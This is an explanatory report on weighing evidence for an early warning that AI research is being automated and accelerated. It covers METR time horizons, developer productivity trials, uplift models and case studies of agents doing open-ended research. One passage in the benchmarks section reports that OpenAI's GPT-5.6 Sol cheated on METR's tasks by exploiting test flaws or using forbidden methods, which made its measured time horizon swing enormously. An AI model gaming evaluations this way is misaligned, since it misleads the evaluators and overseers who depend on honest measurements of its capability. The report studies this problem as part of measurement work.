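# Weighing conflicting evidence for an early warning of automated AI research

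## What an early warning has to detect, and why the evidence conflicts

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems, including developing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models. Leading AI companies now give part of this work to their own AI systems, a practice usually called the automation of AI research. Forecasters want to know as early as possible whether this automation speeds up AI progress, because faster progress would leave companies and governments less time to understand new systems and prepare for them. They have looked at benchmark scores, controlled trials, surveys, spending data and company records, and found conflicting evidence.

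The evidence already conflicted in mid-2025. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours and were improving rapidly. In the same months, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

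The trial results and the programmers' estimates could not both be right, because both concerned time per task. The benchmark results were compatible with the trial's, because they measured what AI can finish on its own, usually in self-contained tasks with automatic scoring. A system can do well on such tests and still slow down a person who has worked on the same large codebase for years. None of these results showed whether AI research itself was moving faster, since the trial took place in mature open-source projects rather than inside an AI company.

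### Automation and acceleration

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters together to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on the workshop in *When AI Builds AI* and divide AI research into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. AI appears to help most with engineering, especially coding. Current benchmarks also mostly cover engineering, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Much of the evidence is therefore about engineering, and forecasters have to guess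 how far it applies to choosing ideas and directing research.

Automation is partial when AI does some of the work, which can mean anything from suggesting hypotheses to writing most of the code, and full when AI systems drive the whole process. Acceleration is an increase in the speed of progress, and a company can have a lot of automation with little acceleration, or the reverse. METR (2026) criticised the February 2026 risk report of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, for overlooking that AI research might speed up substantially before full automation.

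It is just as possible for AI to do much of the research without accelerating progress. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over coding and experiments but cannot devise whole research programmes, so the work left to humans limits the pace of the rest. In another, AI does an ever larger share of the research, but it makes too few discoveries to sustain the process, and capabilities level off. In a third, progress is very fast and people remain central, because each advance creates new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. New data may not settle which of these is under way, since each camp can explain away results that do not fit its view. An early warning therefore has to detect acceleration, and the share of the work that AI performs is only a clue to it.

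### From a faster task to faster progress

Several steps separate a programmer finishing a task sooner from faster AI progress overall. Most studies measure a single step, and a large gain at one step can produce a smaller gain at the next.

| Quantity | Definition | What can weaken its effect on the next quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift | How many times faster a person completes given tasks with AI than without it | The tasks may be a small part of the job, or of little value |
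| Value uplift | How many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it | Colleagues whose work AI does not speed up may hold the others back |
| Labour uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies the effective research labour of a whole organisation | Experiments also need computing power |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | How quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls | Capability also depends on how much computing power goes into training |
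| Acceleration factor | The current rate of AI capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period | None: this is the quantity a warning is about |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is an example of a task-level measurement. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an AI model further training) run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the experiment compared two AI models, it didn't measure how much either speeds up a person who would otherwise work without AI. The task also had a clear goal and a number to improve, which most research lacks.

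AI can increase speed and value by different amounts because people change what they do once a task becomes quicker. METR (2026) therefore asked about the two separately in a survey, and described value in terms of what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Kwa (2026), who works at METR, gives examples from his own office, such as a tool that draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project, which nobody there would have written by hand. AI may make such a tool more than twenty times faster to build, but the tool adds little to the research.

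A tenfold labour uplift can be pictured as a company whose staff live through ten working days for every day that passes outside. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns against picturing it as a company in which every researcher has become a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one. The ten-day picture also assumes that all staff speed up equally, so an average of individual uplifts can mislead when they don't. If engineers work four times faster while the people who choose the experiments work at their old speed, finished code piles up waiting for a decision.

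Chan and colleagues measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power developers need to reach the same benchmark score. If they need half as much this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. The acceleration factor covers everything that makes AI more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put it at about 2 for Anthropic, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

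### Amdahl's law and the Cobb-Douglas model

Two formulas describe how gains shrink from one step to the next. Amdahl's law comes from computer science and deals with bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a researcher spends eight hours on code and eight hours on everything else, and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the sixteen hours become nine. The overall speed-up is 16/9, or about 1.78. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because the other eight hours remain. In general, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the original time spent on the work that AI accelerates.

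The law assumes that the researcher goes on doing the same mix of work. In practice someone who can code eight times faster may write more code, for instance to try several versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa uses a more general formula from economics that allows for this:

uplift = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra code can stand in for other work. At σ = 0 it cannot substitute at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, which gives an uplift of 1.78 in the example. As σ approaches 1, the uplift approaches *s*^*f*, or 2.83. At σ = 2 it is 4.5. The same eightfold gain in coding speed is therefore compatible with an overall uplift from 1.78 to 4.5, and measuring coding speed alone cannot narrow that range. Kwa argues that the total amount of code is more informative because it also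 reflects how researchers shift their time. That holds only if they divide their time sensibly and a line of AI-written code is as useful as a line written by hand. Not all of his colleagues at METR accept the modelling.

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments, which run on computing power, or compute for short. A Cobb-Douglas model, a standard tool for combining two inputs, captures this:

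progress ∝ labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

Progress here means the rate of algorithmic progress, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much labour matters relative to compute. If *a* is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.41 times faster, and doubling progress takes four times the labour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, has proposed 0.55, which Tadepalli (2026) also uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. At that value, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. At 0.3, it would take ten times.

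Cotra applies this reasoning in reverse, starting from a doubling of overall progress and working out the labour uplift it would require. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, algorithmic progress has to more than double for the total to double. It has to triple if the two sources contribute equally, or become 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contribute two-thirds. Cotra takes a range of 2 to 3 and squares it, as the model requires at *a* = 0.5, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work. The result is very uncertain, as she says, but it shows that a modest acceleration in progress can imply a very large change in how researchers work.

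Some contradictions become less severe once each number is placed in this sequence. In March 2026 the median respondent in a survey of Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in output. In April the company stated that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Both statements could be true, because they describe different quantities. But in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calculates that if researchers really worked as though they were four times faster, AI progress would be about 1.75 times faster, which is not far from a doubling. His own low-confidence guess was that the true speed-up of labour was about 1.55 times. The steps between the two quantities explain some of the gap, and exaggerated self-reports most likely explain the rest.

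It is hard to infer AI's contribution from the pace of progress, because growth in compute also speeds up research. With Greenblatt's exponents, a company that triples its research compute gets about 1.6 times the effective research input without any help from AI. Tadepalli argues that AI uplift also gives a company a strong reason to buy more compute, because researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them. Until the growth in compute is separated out, an acceleration factor of 2 is therefore weak evidence of the size of the labour uplift.

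### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator moves before the change it is meant to signal, and a lagging indicator moves only afterwards. Toner and colleagues explain that benchmarks can be leading indicators because AI has to be capable of a task before anyone hands it over. Benchmarks are also detailed and easy to repeat, but they do not reproduce real working conditions. Data on how companies use AI come from real work but lag behind it. Hiring figures may be especially slow because, if AI takes over research quickly, human staff could lose their role in it well before the company changes whom it hires or dismisses.

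Benchmarks can give early warning only for the tasks they cover. The CSET report arranges AI research tasks as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then experiments, then ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026 its authors knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Full automation depends on those rungs, and evidence about them may not appear until shortly before full automation happens. As a partial remedy, the report suggests tracking how long AI takes to climb from each lower rung to the next.

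The acceleration factor comes closest to measuring what forecasters want to know, but it necessarily lags, because analysts need enough new models to estimate a rate of progress and compare it with an earlier one. Outsiders wait longer, because companies often use new models internally before they release them. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models in 2026 could have seen a single jump, at the model Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading was untenable once the company's internal models were included.

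### Misses, false alarms and lead time

A warning system can miss an acceleration in AI research, either by giving no warning or by giving one too late to be useful. It can also give a false alarm when there is no acceleration. With the same evidence, lowering the threshold for a warning reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires better evidence.

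A false alarm may lead to needless restrictions on useful work and make people pay less attention to the next warning. Toner and colleagues worry most about missing an enormous acceleration that happens secretly inside AI companies and has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. A milder miss may already have occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July 2026 models had crossed its early-warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe was low.

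Lead time is the interval between a warning and the moment by which a response has to be in place. Institutions need a lot of it because, as Chan and colleagues note, understanding a new technology and developing a suitable response already takes years. Faster AI progress does not make legislatures or regulators quicker, and it shortens the time they have. At an acceleration factor of 2, a capability that was three years away at the old pace arrives in eighteen months, or sooner if the factor keeps rising. A forecaster who waits six months for firmer evidence uses up a third of those eighteen months.

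Governments may still have time to act after AI research itself has sped up. AI that can automate AI research might need large amounts of data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in fields such as materials science or manufacturing. Some participants in the CSET workshop expected such a delay. Others thought it self-evident that AI this good at research would soon be good at most other things.

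## Benchmarks and tests of autonomous work

The best-known measure of what AI can do on its own is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR found that the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes. They also found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before METR's November 2026 update.

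### Estimating a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, using a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps.

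The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 0.5. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the formula gives 0.8, is *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*). If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when *β* is 1 and 45 minutes when *β* is 0.5.

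A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works alone for two hours. Length is also only a rough guide to difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Models can also do some very long tasks well before their horizons reach that length. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported evidence in April 2026 that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

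The human times are a weak point, with errors in both directions. METR's testers know less about each task than a professional who works on the same code every day, so METR thinks its times are probably too long, which makes the AI look better than it would next to an experienced employee. But averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, which makes the times too short. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

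The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower than it is.

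A doubling of the time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so a model in that range could gain almost four doublings from a small improvement. Outside that range, difficulty did rise almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, so recent doublings are easier to compare with each other than with those of a few years ago.

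### When models outgrow the tasks

To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. The suite had always had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range relevant to the leading models of its time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that human completion times are more often guesses for the long tasks. METR expanded the suite in January 2026, but this helped only briefly. In March, Cotra described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of it.

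| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

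METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The upper end of METR's interval for the model's time horizon is about 6.5 times the lower end. That is 2.7 doublings, or almost eleven months of progress at four months per doubling, so the result could not show whether progress had sped up. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead extrapolates from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours for Mythos Preview, which is outside METR's interval.

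A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the result depended almost entirely on that choice, as the table shows. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. Relying on the trend is awkward for an early warning, because forecasters want to detect departures from it.

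Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the models would keep improving in the meantime. METR extended the suite in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They describe these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

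### Tests of AI research

Several benchmarks cover AI research more directly than METR's general suite does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists the main ones. RE-Bench compares AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to train small language models to answer questions better. CORE-Bench requires agents to reproduce the results of published studies from the original code and data.

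AI agents have beaten the human baseline at making a small language model train faster, and they reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. With only three tasks of that length, the test stops being informative once a model completes the third. Tests that reward a faster program or a more accurate model have no fixed maximum score, so they can still be used to rank AI systems. But once every leading system beats the human experts, the scores are little help in judging how much of a researcher's job AI could take over.

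There is less evidence on the choice of research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Such predictions are relevant to deciding which experiments deserve computing power. However, the experimenters supplied both ideas and the benchmark that determined which was better. A researcher usually has to come up with the options and decide what would count as success.

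METR's November update included two tests of this harder kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The results fit a common explanation of uneven progress, which is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a program can check the answer. This is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm.

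### Two case studies of open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test of the whole research process, which they call a shadow evaluation. They obtained the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not find the answers online. An agent tried to answer each question. Researchers who had spent months on the same question for the original paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

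They preferred it to anonymous peer review, which others had used to test AI-written papers, because conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and around half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

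The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The second was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and ask AI reviewers for feedback. The team intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

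The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who were asked beforehand and answered, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The original authors found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and noted some minor findings of interest. Even so, they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

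Most of the problems began when an idea failed. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. It then argued that no method of the kind it had been looking for could work, which the human reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Neither agent started over, although each finished with more than half of its usage budget unused.

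AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own reviewing system did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds, yet the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, and agents might overcome this weakness quickly. The experiment could not show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

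### Objections to the case studies

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) presented the results in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, on their website AI as Normal Technology. They acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that this could have influenced the design. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample. These are real weaknesses, but the grades were not close to what acceptance would require, and the human and AI reviewers agreed on many of the faults.

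One reader objected that the study tested the scaffold, an open-source program called OpenClaw, as much as the model. Keeping track of time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on both. Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated this and repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent improved by finding a dataset with real changes in the data, but it used up its usage budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. A poor scaffold is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the poor results, although the team spent less time adapting Codex.

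The choice of models matters more for a verdict on late 2026. The study did not cover Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5 does better on tasks with a clear score, such as the script in METR's fixed-task experiment. A comparison of seven models quoted in *Loop Daily* (2026) also ranked it first overall on automatically scored research tasks. Neither result involved deciding what to investigate. Models still fell short in METR's November tests, which required judgement, so the weakness had not disappeared by then.

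The strongest reply is that the results are correct but not relevant, because AI research might speed up a great deal without any agent writing a good paper alone. This could happen if people choose the questions and AI does the engineering, or if much of the progress comes from improving well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not a broad acceleration. The case studies are good evidence that companies could not hand a week of open-ended research to mid-2026 agents and expect publishable work, but weak evidence about whether AI was already making human researchers faster.

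### From passing tests to usable work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. They come with complete instructions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. In real projects, code also has to be readable and fit in with other people's work. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Benchmark scores therefore overstate how much of an agent's output a team could use without further work.

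In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and AI performance inside OpenAI and Google, using data from the two companies. He estimated METR-style horizons from a capability index, a single score fitted to many benchmarks. For the same models at 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model of 1 September 2026, he estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

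The size of this gap is doubtful. The benchmark figure is an extrapolation well beyond the range where METR trusts its own suite. The internal figures may also be low for reasons unrelated to task length. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, AI cannot reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. The direction of the gap is more credible because it agrees with METR's findings on messy tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that is right, benchmarks exaggerate how fast useful capability is growing as well as its level, and the steady doubling time is less reassuring.

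Training can widen the gap because AI companies buy or generate large numbers of practice tasks in the areas they want to improve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks at the time were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which OpenAI had openly targeted. This training could raise OpenAI's scores on METR's tasks faster than its models' general ability, even if the company didn't have METR's plot in mind. Contamination, where test questions or their solutions end up in the training data, also raises scores. METR keeps some tasks private to guard against this, and the case studies used unpublished questions for the same reason.

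Other flaws make AI look less capable than it is. Elicitation means giving a model the instructions, tools and computing budget it needs to perform at its best, and testers who do it badly underestimate the model. In trial runs for the case studies, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced work so poor that the team did not send it to the graders. On PostTrainBench, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Safety restrictions can also make a model look less capable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures instead of passing those questions to Opus 4.8.

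Most of these tests also leave out the human collaborator. A supervisor who checked on the persona project once a day could have taken a few minutes to tell the agent to go back to its other ideas. Tests of autonomous work therefore tend to underestimate what a researcher and an AI can do together. But collaboration also takes time, and AI slowed down the programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

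## Randomised trials of people working with AI

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. Skilled people and easy tasks then tend to be spread evenly between the two groups, so any difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the AI. Researchers don't have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

### METR's trial of early 2025

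Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers through METR's professional networks and by contacting active contributors to popular open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task.

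Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They could choose any AI tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In simplified form, METR's statistical model was

log(*T*) = *a* + *b* × *A* + *c* × log(*F*) + error

Here *T* is the time a task took and *F* is the developer's advance estimate of the time without AI. *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time due to AI is *e*^*b* − 1, so a *b* of 0.17 corresponds to the 19% increase that METR found, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, so without the adjustment for *F* the difference would have been 34%.

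Earlier field experiments measured output, such as lines of code. METR defined the tasks before randomisation because AI can inflate such counts without making anyone more productive. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, even though the work took longer.

Screen recordings and interviews suggested some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, although 16 developers are too few for firm conclusions about types of task. METR thought AI might already help on new projects or unfamiliar code. The slowdown was measured among experts working on familiar code with tools from early 2025, which are long out of date.

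### The gap between belief and measurement

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had taken 80 minutes with it but had actually taken 119. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

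The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. Some said that the work took less effort with AI, and they may have assumed that it also took less time.

METR considered this gap better established than the slowdown. Even at the favourable end of the interval, AI made tasks take 2% longer, which is far from a 20% saving. METR also thought the gap was more likely than the exact slowdown to appear in other settings. The gap is a reason for caution about surveys such as METR's later one, in which technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. But the trial measured the gap in only 16 people, so its size cannot be used to correct estimates from other groups.

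### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. The data covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and some of the new ones worked on smaller and younger projects. In the table, a speed uplift below 1 is a slowdown.

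| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed uplift (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up, but the two intervals overlap slightly, and six of the original sixteen did not come back. Both results from the follow-up are compatible with no effect. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

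The main reason was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. The trial therefore lacked many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

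Suppose a group of developers has work that would take 100 hours without AI. They submit tasks worth 70 of those hours, and AI cuts the time for these by 5%, to 66.5 hours. They withhold the other 30 hours of work, which AI would cut by 60%, to 12 hours. The trial shows a saving of 5%, but the true saving is 21.5%, because all the work together would take 78.5 hours with AI. Randomising the submitted tasks can't correct this error, because the developers have already withheld the others. If AI would cut the withheld work by only 12%, the true saving would be 7.1%. The size of the bias therefore depends on tasks that nobody timed. METR's survey figure isn't enough to determine it, because it measures a share of developers, not a share of their work.

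The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the tasks that developers did submit to estimate how much the missing ones could matter. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the estimate could still be too low. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand, a saving of 90%, which is far larger than any in TFD's calculation.

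Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest by hand, work without AI will look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording their time. When an agent works for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, a developer could reasonably record either figure. This error could bias the result in either direction, but METR considered it less serious than the missing people and tasks. It judged that its estimate was probably a lower bound.

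METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned task. It could also assign each developer to work with AI on every task or on none. That would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. In METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, all participants had AI, which avoided refusals but left no group working without it.

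### Trials with newer tools

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial that came closer to AI research and found a much larger effect. The trial measured how long it takes to reproduce a result from a published paper using the paper's code and data. Five co-authors made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with GPT-5.4 in Codex, on 20 papers from machine learning and social science. The attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the attempts by hand hit the three-hour limit and none of those with AI did.

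The task suited AI agents well because it involved unfamiliar code, a clear target and a lot of tedious setup. In 19 of the 25 attempts, the agent did everything itself. This agrees with CORE-Bench, the benchmark version of the task, on which agents score close to 100%. However, the participants were authors of the study and knew when they were using AI, and there were no verified results to check the reproductions against. The trial also can't show how much of the difference from METR's results is due to the newer model and how much to the kind of work.

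Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger trial. From March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code. None of them had used coding agents before. Over the following six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but the two groups did not differ in how many papers they submitted or posted. Six months may be too short to produce a paper. The time saved on analysis may also do little to speed up the writing and revising that follow, as Amdahl's law would predict.

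The control group could use AI too, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those with free access. The differences for data cleaning and robustness checks were similar. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering someone a coding agent, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one. Anthropic also found that researchers who adopted coding agents on their own produced more than those who did not. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools.

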